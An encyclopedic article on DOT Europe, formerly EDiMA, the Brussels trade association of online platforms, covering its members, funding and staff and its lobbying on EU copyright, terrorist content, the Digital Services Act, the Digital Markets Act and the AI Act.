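# DOT Europe (formerly EDiMA): the online platforms' trade association in Brussels and its lobbying on the AI Act

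## The association: history, members, money and staff

DOT Europe is a trade association in Brussels that represents internet companies before the institutions of the European Union. Its membership list of June 2024 included Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, as well as smaller firms such as Etsy and Mozilla. The association has about five staff and takes in roughly €750,000 a year in membership fees. This is little for a body that represents some of the world's largest companies, partly because they also lobby under their own names and through other associations. DOT Europe's budget is therefore a poor guide to what its members spend on lobbying.

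DOT Europe lobbies on copyright, online content and consumer law. Since 2021 it has also lobbied on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024.

### How EU laws come about, and where lobbyists act

An EU law normally starts with the European Commission, the EU's executive, which consults the public and then proposes a text. Lobbyists answer the consultations and try to meet the officials drafting the proposal. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the national governments. In Parliament, a committee drafts amendments under a lead member, and an association can offer that member ready-made wording. In the Council, national civil servants negotiate compromise texts under whichever government holds the six-month presidency, so lobbyists approach the presidency's staff, the ministries at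 home and the attachés they post to Brussels. Once Parliament and Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in a trilogue, the closed negotiation that settles the final text. Outsiders see little of it, and an association that wants a word changed has to know who is negotiating. After the law is adopted, the Commission issues guidelines on what it means and, for some laws, invites companies and other experts to help write codes of practice.

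According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), DOT Europe briefed staff of the Belgian Council presidency in March 2024 on the proposed regulation against child sexual abuse material and presented its own amendment. It also hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to criticise Parliament's text of a separate law on how data protection authorities handle cross-border cases, presented the results to national representatives in a webinar, and sent recommendations to all three institutions once the trilogues had begun. The association says a later Council text on the child abuse regulation reflected its suggestions, but only a comparison of the drafts could confirm this.

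### From EDiMA to DOT Europe

The association began in 2000 as the European Digital Media Association, or EDiMA. DOT Europe gives the year on its website but does not name the founders. In February 2012 it joined the EU Transparency Register, where lobbying organisations publicly declare their spending, their staff and the laws they target. Much of the information below on money and meetings comes from LobbyFacts' *DOT Europe*, an April 2024 copy of the association's register entry. LobbyFacts is a database that archives and sorts these entries. Two groups that campaign for limits on corporate lobbying run it, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany.

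Spotify and Etsy joined in 2020, and then TikTok, by which time the association had 20 members. TikTok probably joined around the middle of that year. EDiMA's announcement is undated, but its notes link to a reply to a Commission consultation on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the law on platforms' duties over content, and that file dates from June 2020.

The new name followed within months. The director general reacted to the Commission's DSA proposal on the day it was published in December 2020, under the name "DOT Europe (formerly EDiMA)". DOT stands for digital, online and tech.

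DOT Europe announced in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it would rebrand in June 2026, but did not explain whether this meant a new name or only a new look. The name DOT Europe was still in use through the first half of that year. The association was one of 22 that signed BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), an appeal to governments over EU data rules, under that name. The German federal register of lobbyists still listed it as DOT Europe AISBL on 29 June 2026. AISBL is the Belgian legal form for an international non-profit association.

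### Members, board and the rule of consensus

When DOT Europe (2021) published its first position on the AI Act in September 2021, it named 21 members. They included Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, the social networks TikTok, Twitter, Snap and Nextdoor, the marketplaces eBay, Etsy, Allegro and OLX, and the travel companies Expedia and Airbnb. The rest were Spotify, Yelp, Yahoo, the browser maker Mozilla, the mobile games company King and the events platform Hopin. Most are American, though Spotify, Allegro and a few others have European roots.

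DOT Europe (2024) announced Alibaba, the Chinese marketplace company, as a new member on 13 June 2024 and gave an updated list of 22 members. Allegro, Hopin and Yelp were no longer on it, while Alibaba, Discord, Dropbox and Indeed had been added. Facebook and Twitter appeared under their new names, Meta and X.

The association declared 21 members to the German register for 1 April 2026, but the register does not name them. At least one company must therefore have left after June 2024. Apple and Google were still members in 2025, since both had people on the board. For Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, the June 2024 list is firmer evidence than the 2026 count, which does not show whether they were still members.

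In spring 2025, the board's members came from nine companies. Ana Perdigao of Expedia Group was president, and James Waterworth of Amazon and Karen Massin of Google were vice-presidents. The other members came from X, Apple, Yahoo, Airbnb, King and Spotify. Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had no seat. The board thus combined three of the biggest firms, Amazon, Apple and Google, with smaller ones.

DOT Europe calls itself a "consensus based organisation", so its papers will tend to leave out whatever divides its members. The clearest case is age assurance, meaning the methods by which an online service checks or estimates a user's age. DOT Europe acknowledges in its report for 2024 that members "hold diverse views" on the subject. They did agree on a set of principles: checks should build on existing tools, protect privacy, fit the level of risk, and be effective, accessible, affordable and interoperable,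 with stakeholders working together. Few people would object to these principles, which leave open whether the individual app or the app store should do the checking. On that question, a member that runs an app store and a member that only supplies an app have opposite interests.

DOT Europe is also likely to stay silent on some questions of competition law. Spotify and Apple both sat on its board in 2025, a year after the Commission fined Apple more than 1.8 billion euros in a case that began with a complaint from Spotify. When DOT Europe takes no position on a question, its members may not care about it, or they may have strong but conflicting views.

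A company that cannot persuade one association to adopt its view can try another. CCIA Europe (2026), the Brussels arm of an American technology association, welcomed Airbnb as a member in March 2026, a year after Airbnb held a seat on DOT Europe's board. CCIA Europe and DOT Europe both signed the joint statement on data rules, so policymakers heard the same message from two associations whose memberships may overlap.

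### Money and staff

Two public registers hold figures on DOT Europe. They cover different years and measure different things.

| | EU Transparency Register | German federal register |
|---|---|---|
| Source | LobbyFacts | Lobbyregister |
| Financial year | 2023 | 2025 |
| Staff, in full-time equivalents | 4 | 5 |
| Lobbying costs | 700,000 to 799,999 euros | 0 euros |
| Membership fees | no figure | 740,001 to 750,000 euros |

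The German register covers lobbying of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, and of the federal government, according to the heading of Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). DOT Europe declared that it spent nothing on lobbying either of them in 2025. That figure does not cover Brussels, where the association does its main work. The same entry lists five full-time equivalents, which is hard to reconcile with zero spending. DOT Europe most likely counted its whole Brussels team but reported only its German spending. It joined the register on 18 May 2026.

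Organisations report their own figures in both registers, and the EU figure is a range 100,000 euros wide. Still, the two entries support each other. Fees of about 745,000 euros in 2025 would cover costs of the size the association declared for 2023, and a staff of four or five fits a budget of that size. In its German entry, the association also declared no gifts and no public grants above 10,000 euros. The fees average about 35,000 euros for each of the 21 members, though the companies may well pay unequal shares.

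Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the technology industry's total declared EU lobbying budget at about 97 million euros in 2021, 113 million in 2023 and 151 million in 2025. DOT Europe's fee income is 0.49 percent of the 2025 total. The comparison is rough because it sets one association's income against an industry's declared costs, but no plausible correction would make DOT Europe a large spender. The industry total rose by a third between 2023 and 2025, while DOT Europe's budget hardly changed, as far as the two registers show, so the industry's additional spending went through other channels.

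Part of it will have gone to the members' own lobbying, which they declare separately. Members can also attend the same meetings as the association. On 16 June 2022 DOT Europe took part in talks on disinformation with Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market. LobbyFacts lists Meta, Microsoft, Twitter and TikTok, all members of the association at the time, among the other participants.

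*The lobby firepower of Big Tech undermines democracy* (2021) sets out the campaign groups' wider case that a few digital companies hold monopoly power and want "to become the market itself". DOT Europe is one of these companies' instruments, and an inexpensive one. Its accounts neither support nor weaken the claim, which concerns the companies' combined resources.

### Meetings with officials

The same LobbyFacts page lists 36 high-level meetings with the Commission between January 2015 and March 2024. The real number is probably a little lower, because some meetings seem to have been entered more than once. Three entries for 16 September 2022 name the same adviser to Breton, and two for 7 March 2017 name the same pair of advisers.

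No entry gives artificial intelligence as its subject. The usual topics are copyright, disinformation, platform rules and the "digital single market", the Commission's programme of the 2010s for removing national barriers online. Only eight entries date from after April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. One of these has no subject. Another, from March 2024, concerns the next Commission's priorities in digital policy, and AI could easily have come up in that conversation.

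DOT Europe may have lobbied the Commission on AI without it appearing in the list, which covers only commissioners, their personal advisers and the directors-general who head the Commission's departments. The list leaves out Parliament, the Council, and the Commission's directors, heads of unit and desk officers, who do most of the drafting. In June 2024, for example, a head of unit and her team came to a meeting of DOT Europe's working group on data to discuss privacy rules. For 2024, DOT Europe counted 33 meetings with Commission officials, nearly as many as LobbyFacts shows for nine years at the top level, along with 30 with member states and Council officials and 45 with members and staff of Parliament. If those counts are roughly right, most of the association's contacts take place well below the level that the list covers.

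### The annual report with the comments left in

DOT Europe attached its 2025 annual report to its entry in the German register, in the field for annual accounts or activity reports. The file contains no accounts, and it includes an editor's comments on the draft, which somebody forgot to remove. This gives some reason to question the counts in the previous year's report.

Most of the comments are harmless, such as a request for a smaller logo. One exception is on page 8, which gives the year's totals of speaking engagements, stakeholder meetings, and meetings with the Commission, the member states and Parliament. The reviewer wrote, "I would delete this page since the figures are made up", and suggested a collage of photographs instead.

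The remark is evidence that someone with access to the draft believed the figures had no basis, and that the association filed the document with a public register anyway. It does not identify the reviewer or prove the figures false. They may have been placeholders that a colleague later replaced with real counts without deleting the comment. The remark concerns one page of one report, and the 2024 figures carry no such remark. Still, the 2025 meeting totals are too doubtful to use as evidence.

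Other parts of the DOT Europe report suggest haste more than invention. The page on staff repeats the previous year's text, and a comment left on the page says so. The page about LinkedIn lists 2,278 reactions as an 8 percent rise, but the 2024 report has the same number. The stated 16 percent rise in post impressions, from 129,734 to 150,429, is correct. A photograph of the association's 25th anniversary is dated 2024, a year too early for a body that began in 2000. The descriptions of policy work are more useful than the totals because they name laws, months and often officials, so outsiders can check each one.

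### Directors general

Because the association has so few staff, its director general matters a lot. Siada El Ramly held the post when the association changed its name, and still held it when it published its first paper on the AI Act in 2021.

Constantin Gissler took over in 2024. According to his biography on the DOT Europe website, he assisted a member of the European Parliament, ran an office for the German technology association Bitkom, and then worked on EU public policy for Amazon, one of DOT Europe's members, with a focus on platform regulation and competition. He then headed government affairs in Europe for Via Transportation, a mobility company, before joining DOT Europe.

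Benjamin Brake succeeded him at the start of 2026. According to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, Brake worked on the EU's data protection law at the German justice ministry, then represented IBM's EU policy interests in Berlin, and later became a director general in the federal ministry for digital affairs and transport, where he dealt with a wide range of EU digital policy. He left that post in June 2025, according to the German Lobbyregister entry, about half a year before he took over an association that lobbies in the same field. He is the only person the entry names as lobbying for the association.

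## Lobbying on copyright, terrorist content and platform rules

Much of DOT Europe's work on online content defends a rule as old as the association. Under the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, a host (a company that stores what its users upload) is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, but it must act once it knows. Authorities may order a host to remove illegal material but may not impose a general duty to monitor, as a study for the European Parliament (2017) explains. This liability shield matters most to platforms that carry more uploads than any staff could check. From 2016 onwards, the Commission proposed several laws that affected the shield.

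### Copyright: Article 13 and the fight over filters

In September 2016 the Commission proposed a new Copyright Directive. Article 13 made platforms responsible for keeping unlicensed works out of their users' uploads, and called for technology that recognises such works. The music industry wanted the article because it thought YouTube paid too little for music, a shortfall it called the "value gap". Article 11 gave press publishers a right over the snippets of their articles that services such as Google News display.

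Opponents expected automatic filters because a platform liable for every upload has to check every upload, and only software can do that at the scale of YouTube or Facebook. The software compares each file with a database of protected works. It can find a match, but it often cannot tell piracy from quotation or parody, and a platform that risks damages for whatever it misses will tend to block the doubtful cases. Siada El Ramly, then the head of EDiMA, made this argument to the news agency AFP, as Pigman (2018) reported in *EU copyright war 'a shame', says big tech lobby*. She said platforms would take down "anything that could be perceived as a copyright infringement", including pictures and lines of code. She also argued against Article 11, citing Spain, where Google had closed its news service after a similar law and, she said, small publishers had folded.

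Corporate Europe Observatory's *Copyright Directive* (2018) gives the fullest account of the lobbying on both sides. EDiMA first approached the members of Parliament who were handling the law, and later all 750. It sent them a letter with the text blacked out, which likened upload filters to the military censorship of 1918. The letter backfired with at least one member, who replied that he now supported Article 13 "more than ever". Vans with EDiMA's slogans circled the square outside the Parliament. EDiMA also served filtered coffee and used a Twitter account to catch members infringing copyright themselves. The consultancy Red Flag designed these stunts and declared at least €100,000 for such work in 2017. EDiMA declared a lobbying budget of between €300,000 and €399,999 for that year.

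Rightsholders had better access to the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory found that senior officials' calendars had recorded 765 encounters with lobbyists on copyright since November 2014, over 93 percent of them with corporate interests. The recording industry's federation, IFPI, had 37, the Federation of European Publishers 27 and Google 22. Google and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE were the only technology interests in the top 20. LobbyFacts lists six EDiMA meetings with copyright in the subject line between 2015 and 2018. These counts exclude lobbying in Parliament, where EDiMA put much of its effort and few members published their meetings at the time.

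The rightsholders also used stunts, including an empty CD and a condom sent to members of Parliament, and they made an issue of Google's lobbying. The trade body UK Music estimated Google's lobbying spending at €31 million by adding the company's whole EU lobbying budget to the budgets of every association and think tank it belonged to. Corporate Europe Observatory rejected that figure, and its objection carries some weight because the group is a critic of corporate lobbying.

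Civil society groups such as the digital rights network EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC also opposed Article 13, but they wanted no filters, while Google wanted no liability. Communia's *Upload Filters* warned that filters would block lawful speech and that smaller platforms could not afford them. Cost was hardly an obstacle for EDiMA's largest members. Google already ran its own filter, Content ID, and could have sold it to competitors. The Council's draft would have spared platforms from liability if they used the best filters available, which Corporate Europe Observatory thought was close to what Google and Facebook wanted.

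Rightsholders accused the campaigners of acting as a front for Google. The American technology association CCIA provided two thirds of the funding of Copyright for Creativity, the coalition behind a mass email campaign. But the coalition disclosed this, and its members included groups that regularly opposed technology companies on other laws. Corporate Europe Observatory found no evidence of a fake grassroots movement, though it acknowledged that the Open Society Foundation funded both it and the coalition.

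Parliament adopted the directive on 26 March 2019 by 348 votes to 274, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament approves the new Directive on Copyright*. LSE's *The interest group politics of online content regulation* (2023) reports that opponents came only five votes short of stopping it. That margin comes from a procedural vote the same day on whether to reopen the text for amendments.

Article 13 became Article 17, which requires platforms to seek licences for what their users upload. Without a licence, a platform is liable unless it can show that it made "best efforts" to obtain one and to keep out works that rightsholders had identified, and that it acted promptly on their notices. The article does not mention filters, and it rules out a general monitoring duty. Managing IP's *The EU Copyright Directive* notes that it exempts open-source software platforms and non-profit encyclopaedias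 such as Wikipedia. It also exempts online marketplaces, which helped EDiMA members such as eBay, Allegro and OLX.

On the day of the vote, EDiMA acknowledged that the text had "improved significantly" and said it was satisfied with some of the limits on its scope. It still rejected the law, arguing that Article 13 imposed a monitoring duty that the e-Commerce Directive forbids. In April 2022 the EU's Court of Justice, ruling on a challenge by Poland, accepted that large platforms would need automatic filters, much as El Ramly had predicted, but upheld the article because of its safeguards for lawful uploads.

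### Terrorist content: the one-hour rule

In March 2018 the Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that platforms remove terrorist content within an hour of an official referral, a limit that later became law. EDiMA objected that the limit would harm take-down systems, according to MLex's *Online platforms say EU illegal-content recommendation is a missed opportunity* (2018).

Six months later the Commission proposed to make the one-hour deadline binding, starting when a national authority sent a removal order. According to EUbusiness, the proposal also included a duty of care for all platforms and "proactive measures", such as automated detection, for those at risk.

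EDiMA named the terrorist content regulation among its lobbying targets in the Transparency Register, but most of the detailed public requests come from other associations. In December 2018 CCIA (2018) and eight other groups asked ministers to exclude cloud services and delete the duties to monitor and filter. In *Joint letter on Terrorist Content Online Regulation*, published by DIGITALEUROPE (2019), associations asked Parliament to replace the one-hour removal deadline with "as soon as possible", arguing that a small firm without night staff could not meet it. Neither publication lists the signatories, so it is unknown whether EDiMA signed either letter.

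The industry failed to stop the one-hour deadline but got most of the other changes it wanted. According to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), the 2021 regulation requires hosts to remove terrorist content within one hour of an order, although an authority must normally give a host 12 hours' notice before its first order. The proactive measures became "specific measures", which a host must take only after an authority has found it exposed to terrorist content. The host chooses the measures and does not have to use automated tools. The law covers hosts only insofar as they spread material to the public, which excludes most cloud infrastructure.

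The final text therefore went against EDiMA on the one point that its own statement addressed. EDiMA's worry about the quality of removals was reasonable. FRA later found that moderation by authorities and platforms can fall disproportionately on Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny, but it did not isolate the effect of the deadline.

The negotiators also kept a protection for hosts that the Commission had written into its 2018 proposal. Under a compromise text of November 2020, which Statewatch (2020) published, measures a host takes to comply with the regulation "should not in themselves" make it lose the liability shield. EDiMA was asking for the same principle in a much larger law.

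### The Digital Services Act and the online responsibility paper

In January 2020, eleven months before the Commission proposed the DSA, EDiMA published its own plan, the Online Responsibility Framework. It started from a weakness in the liability shield, which protects a host only while the host does not know of illegal content. If a platform searches its own service and leaves up an item that turns out to be illegal, a court may hold that it knew about the illegal content, whereas a platform that never searched is still protected. EDiMA called this a "perverse incentive".

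EDiMA proposed treating responsibility and liability as separate matters. Regulators could judge whether a platform had sound systems against illegal content, while its liability for any single upload stayed limited. Agence Europe reported in *Digital platforms are positioning themselves for future act on digital services* that EDiMA would consider new rules only if they kept the limits on liability and the ban on general monitoring. News publishers disagreed. In its *Reflection paper on the eCommerce Directive and a "Digital Services Act"* (2020), News Media Europe called for the liability rules to be adjusted, arguing that platforms had too little incentive to tackle copyright infringement and disinformation.

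In a further paper in 2020, EDiMA asked for a legal safeguard for voluntary searches. It distinguished this from the American "Good Samaritan" rule, which critics regard as a licence to remove lawful speech. EDiMA's version would include oversight against excessive removal. In another paper that year, EDiMA argued that the DSA should leave out harmful but lawful content, since countries differ over what counts as harmful. The association also met commissioners' advisers about the DSA in February, May and December 2020, according to LobbyFacts.

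| EDiMA's request in 2020 | The DSA as adopted in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Keep the liability shield and the ban on general monitoring | Keeps both (Articles 4 to 6 and 8) |
| Protect hosts that search for illegal content voluntarily | Protects them if they act in good faith and diligently (Article 7) |
| Set minimum contents for notices of illegal content | Sets them (Article 16) |
| Let a human review appeals against removals | Bars fully automated decisions on complaints (Article 20) |
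| Leave out harmful but lawful content | Contains no general duty to remove it, but the largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to minors, elections and public health, among others (Articles 34 and 35) |
| Keep the country-of-origin principle, under which a company answers to its home state | Mostly keeps it, but the Commission supervises the largest platforms |

Under Article 7, a court cannot deny a platform the liability exemption solely because the platform searched for illegal content. But if a moderator finds an illegal video, wrongly judges it lawful and leaves it up, the platform may have the knowledge that ends the exemption, so part of the risk EDiMA described remains.

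On the day of the proposal, EDiMA, by then renamed DOT Europe, said it was "encouraged" that the Commission had taken up some of its points. The proposal closely matches what EDiMA had asked for, but this does not prove influence. The Commission had already stated in 2017 that hosts would not necessarily lose their liability exemption by taking voluntary measures, so it was already inclined to grant EDiMA's request.

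Members also lobbied on their own account, though this is not evidence of what DOT Europe did. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech tried to stop data access for NGOs and public scrutiny* (2022) reports that during the trilogue Spotify opposed having to list in detail the parameters of its recommender systems, the software that selects what a user sees or hears, and welcomed exceptions for trade secrets. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up last-minute lobbying efforts to mitigate impacts* reports that Google fought proposed bans on advertising based on behavioural tracking.

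### Guidance, national laws and regulators

Since the DSA's adoption, DOT Europe has mostly defended the text against additions. According to its annual report, in 2024 it sent the Commission memos listing national laws in conflict with the DSA and commented on draft national rules that governments must notify to Brussels. When governments signed a declaration on online safety that April, DOT Europe (2024) welcomed it but warned that separate national initiatives on checking users' ages could fragment the single market.

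The association also brings regulators and companies together. Its first Online Services Governance Forum, in November 2024, had 70 participants, including representatives of over a dozen Digital Services Coordinators, the national authorities that enforce the DSA. DOT Europe held two more in 2025. The forums may help regulators learn how the services work, but they also give members direct access to the people who supervise them, in a setting the association organises.

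In an October 2025 paper, DOT Europe responded to draft guidelines on how the DSA fits with data protection law. The guidelines came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The paper called them "an important effort" but objected to much of their content (DOT Europe, 2025). One objection concerned recommender systems. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of a person's data. By DOT Europe's account, the draft would have required platforms to present the profiling and non-profiling options equally. DOT Europe replied that the law requires only that the non-profiling option exist and be easy to reach.

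This is a sound reading of the articles on recommender systems. The regulators still had an argument, because few users will pick an option that a platform can make hard to notice, and Article 25 of the DSA restricts manipulative design, citing undue prominence for one choice as an example.

In the same paper DOT Europe defended automated detection. The regulators had written that tools for finding illegal content tend to have high error rates, and DOT Europe called this a "point-in-time assessment" of technology that would improve. Seven years earlier, EDiMA had campaigned on the errors that filters make. The two positions are compatible if what matters is whether platforms can decide for themselves to filter. In 2018 the law would have pushed them into filtering, while Article 7 protects voluntary filtering.

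### Near silence on the Digital Markets Act

The Commission proposed the DMA together with the DSA in December 2020. The DMA proposal listed what "gatekeepers", the companies that control access to large digital markets, must and must not do, and the law adopted in 2022 kept that approach. Apple, for example, must allow rival app stores on the iPhone and let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Of the seven gatekeepers that Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) lists, all except Booking.com had a company on DOT Europe's membership list of April 2024.

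DOT Europe said very little about the DMA in public. Two days after the proposal, it held a joint event with ITI, an American technology association, where it took the panel on the DSA and left the DMA to ITI. Its register entry of April 2024 named some 25 laws and policies as lobbying targets, including toy safety, but not the DMA. Its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 have no section on the DMA either. DIGITALEUROPE, by contrast, published a *Digital Markets Act position paper* (2021).

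A conflict among members is the most likely explanation. Spotify was among the companies behind the *Joint industry letter to EVP Vestager* (2023), which called the DMA "groundbreaking" and urged the Commission to enforce it quickly against Apple. An association that works by consensus could hardly have backed both Spotify and Apple. However, no public document gives this as the reason, and a small staff may have been glad to leave the subject to ITI. Conflict also does not always keep the association quiet. Its register entry included an earlier law on how platforms treat the businesses that sell through them, on which its members' interests also differ.

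The Dutch research group SOMO, with Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, studied who registered for the Commission's 2024 workshops on DMA compliance. They linked about one in five registrants to gatekeepers, either directly or through law firms, consultancies, think tanks and trade associations. This finding describes the companies' wider network and does not show that DOT Europe lobbied on the DMA.

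### Supporting the aim and narrowing the duty

After the copyright defeat, EDiMA changed its methods more than its goals. Its 2020 papers endorsed the fight against illegal content and proposed a scheme for it, then asked for limits on what the law would cover, what platforms would have to do and when they would be liable. DOT Europe took the same approach to the data protection guidelines in 2025.

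The association presents its lobbying as technical help. EDiMA wrote in 2020 that its members had "unparalleled expertise" in dealing with illegal content. Its prediction about copyright filters proved largely right. Lawmakers who do not know how moderation works can easily write a duty that no company can meet, or one that companies meet by deleting too much. Critics see the expertise as a means of weakening rules. In their guide for members of Parliament, *Is Big Tech lobbying you?*, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory describe trade associations as part of a network that amplifies the companies' message. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* accuses the largest companies of trying to "derail or weaken" laws that protect the public.

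Both descriptions can fit the same request, so it helps to look at who else wanted it. Digital rights groups and the UN's special rapporteur on free expression shared EDiMA's fear of upload filters, so that fear is hard to dismiss as mere self-interest. The argument against presenting the two kinds of recommender system equally is different, because it most clearly benefits platforms that earn money from profiling.

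## What DOT Europe asked for while the AI Act was written

The AI Act sorts uses of artificial intelligence by risk and sets stricter duties as the risk rises. Article 5 bans some uses, such as social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for it. High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. Annex III lists eight areas where a system normally counts as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and migration. AI in some products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Article 50 adds transparency duties. For instance, a chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. The Act places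 hardly any duties on most other software, such as spam filters.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Parliament and the Council added such rules during the negotiations, and these became Articles 51 to 56. Most of what DOT Europe said about the AI Act in 2023 concerned these models.

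### Early positions, 2020 and 2021

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper with options for regulating AI. EDiMA responded the same day but made no specific request on AI. Siada El Ramly said the association was "encouraged by this starting point" and looked forward to working with the Commission. The statement also covered a data strategy and a wider digital plan released that day, and recommended EDiMA's Online Responsibility paper from the month before.

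DOT Europe made its first specific requests in September 2021, in its *Position paper on the Artificial Intelligence Act*. It supported a single European framework based on risk but wanted a narrower definition of AI that excluded purely statistical systems and linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources. The Commission's draft included statistical methods, so some ordinary forecasting software might have fallen under the law. The adopted definition covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and a recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people. This is close to the request, although the definition does not mention statistics or linear programming.

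The association also called the rules on training data impractical. It was probably referring to a clause in the draft that required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard that few large data sets could meet. The adopted text requires data sets to be error-free and complete only "to the best extent possible". Other requests were less precise. DOT Europe wanted simpler enforcement, a high-risk category limited to "dangerous and harmful applications", and a clearer balance of responsibilities along the supply chain, which became the main dispute of the next two years.

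### Who should answer for a general-purpose model

Suppose a small company buys access to a language model and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk area, so someone has to show that the tool is accurate and does not discriminate. If the law places this duty on the small company alone, the company must vouch for training data it has never seen, and the model's maker owes it only what their contract says. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a group that studies automated decisions, pointed out that the makers can often impose those contracts. If the duty falls on the maker instead, the maker has to prepare for every high-risk use its customers might find, and may raise its prices or forbid such uses. A start-up that trains its own model would also face the same duty as Google.

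The Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes cited in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023), an investigation for Corporate Europe Observatory. France, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022, proposed duties for the makers of these systems over the objections of some other governments. In December 2022 the Council agreed to apply some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems but left the details to the Commission. In June 2023 Parliament chose separate duties for the makers of "foundation models", large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A Council paper described both approaches as attempts to share responsibility more fairly along the value chain.

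Technology companies replied that a model's risk depends on how it is used, since the same model can write a birthday greeting or help reject a loan application. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency that a maker could not comply with the high-risk rules without knowing what its tool would be used for.

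DOT Europe took the same position in spring 2023, when Parliament's lead members were considering whether to class systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. "Not all GPAI [general-purpose AI] is high risk", it wrote, and it opposed "blanket requirements". It acknowledged that generative AI, which produces text or images, might carry a higher risk, and asked lawmakers to treat it separately from other general-purpose systems. It wanted existing laws to deal with issues such as data protection.

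The argument from use is strong against the high-risk rules as the Commission had drafted them, because those rules were written for systems with an intended purpose. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, traces the difficulty to EU product law, which is likewise written for products with one well-defined purpose. The argument is much weaker against placing any duty at all on model makers. The Bruegel paper notes that they usually know of some risks in advance, as OpenAI knew of language biases in the training data for GPT-4. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* argued that the original developers are best placed to deal with certain risks, and are sometimes the only ones who can. Mozilla was a member of DOT Europe, but it wanted more from model makers than the association asked for in its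 public papers.

Small firms were divided as well. In September 2022 the software association BSA circulated a letter urging the EU to reject the proposed rules on general-purpose AI. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some firms in his network to sign. The alliance advised them not to sign because it saw no benefit for small companies, which would have had to take on the duties if the makers of general-purpose AI were exempt. Another group, Allied for Startups, signed the letter. Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta sponsor the group, but it says that sponsors have no vote. It also says that the rules would have covered many European start-ups too.

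### The papers and letters of autumn 2023

The trilogue began in June 2023, and the negotiators wanted a deal by the end of the year. In its *Discussion paper on generative AI* (13 September 2023), DOT Europe warned against putting speed before quality and offered to clarify technical points.

On 29 September, DOT Europe and 14 other associations signed the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), published by the German digital association BVDW. They wanted the Act to regulate foundation models only when they were used for a high-risk purpose. They also wanted developers to be able "to forbid high-risk uses or to limit liability for actions by third parties". A developer could then have avoided much of the burden by prohibiting uses such as hiring or credit scoring in its terms of use.

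DOT Europe wrote to the negotiators under its own name on 23 October. Its *Open Letter on AI Act Trilogues* (2023) is the most detailed public record of what it wanted from the AI Act. The table compares the letter's six numbered points with the text adopted in 2024, before later amendments changed some of the deadlines. The first point has two rows because it contains two requests with different outcomes. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) has an unofficial copy of the full law.

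| Request in the October letter | Text adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treat profiling as high-risk only if it has significant legal effects on a person | A system in an Annex III area is always high-risk if it profiles people (Article 6(3)) | Refused |
| Leave the largest platforms' recommender systems to the DSA | Annex III does not list them | Met |
| Avoid a multi-tier regime for general-purpose models | Duties for all such models, with more for those that pose "systemic risk" (Articles 51, 53 and 55, Annex XIII) | Refused |
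| Do not ban biometric categorisation in general | Bans systems that infer certain sensitive traits, but not other kinds (Article 5(1)(g)) | Partly met |
| Link duties along the value chain to limits on liability | Divides the duties and lets a provider rule out high-risk uses, but sets no limit on liability (Article 25) | Partly met |
| Avoid broad labelling duties for AI-generated content | Requires machine-readable marks on most such content, but visible labels only in some cases (Article 50) | Partly met |
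| Add no duty to disclose copyrighted training data | Requires a public summary of training content (Article 53) | Refused |

The request on profiling concerned an exemption that the negotiators were already drafting. The adopted version, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, allows a provider to decide that its system is not high-risk even though it belongs to an Annex III area, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The provider must document this assessment and register the system. Software that sorts job applications by date could qualify. A system that profiles people cannot, which rules out software that predicts from personal data how well each applicant would perform. DOT Europe warned against classing every system that profiles as high-risk. The adopted rule does so only within the Annex III areas, so it does not cover a system that profiles users to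 recommend films.

DOT Europe wanted to widen the exemption, which was already a concession to industry. Over a hundred civil society organisations called the exemption a "dangerous loophole", and Parliament's legal service objected that it let producers decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk.

On general-purpose models, the negotiators did what the letter had urged them not to do. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII, including size, test results and number of users. Makers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

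DOT Europe had objected to borrowing the DSA's focus on the platforms with the most users, because such measures "do not capture output risks". Neither computing power nor the number of users shows what harm a model will do, but a fault in a widely used model affects more people. DOT Europe also complained in the letter that the distinction between foundation models and general-purpose AI was unclear. In the spring El Ramly had urged members of Parliament to recognise that distinction, which at the time would have kept most general-purpose systems out of the new rules.

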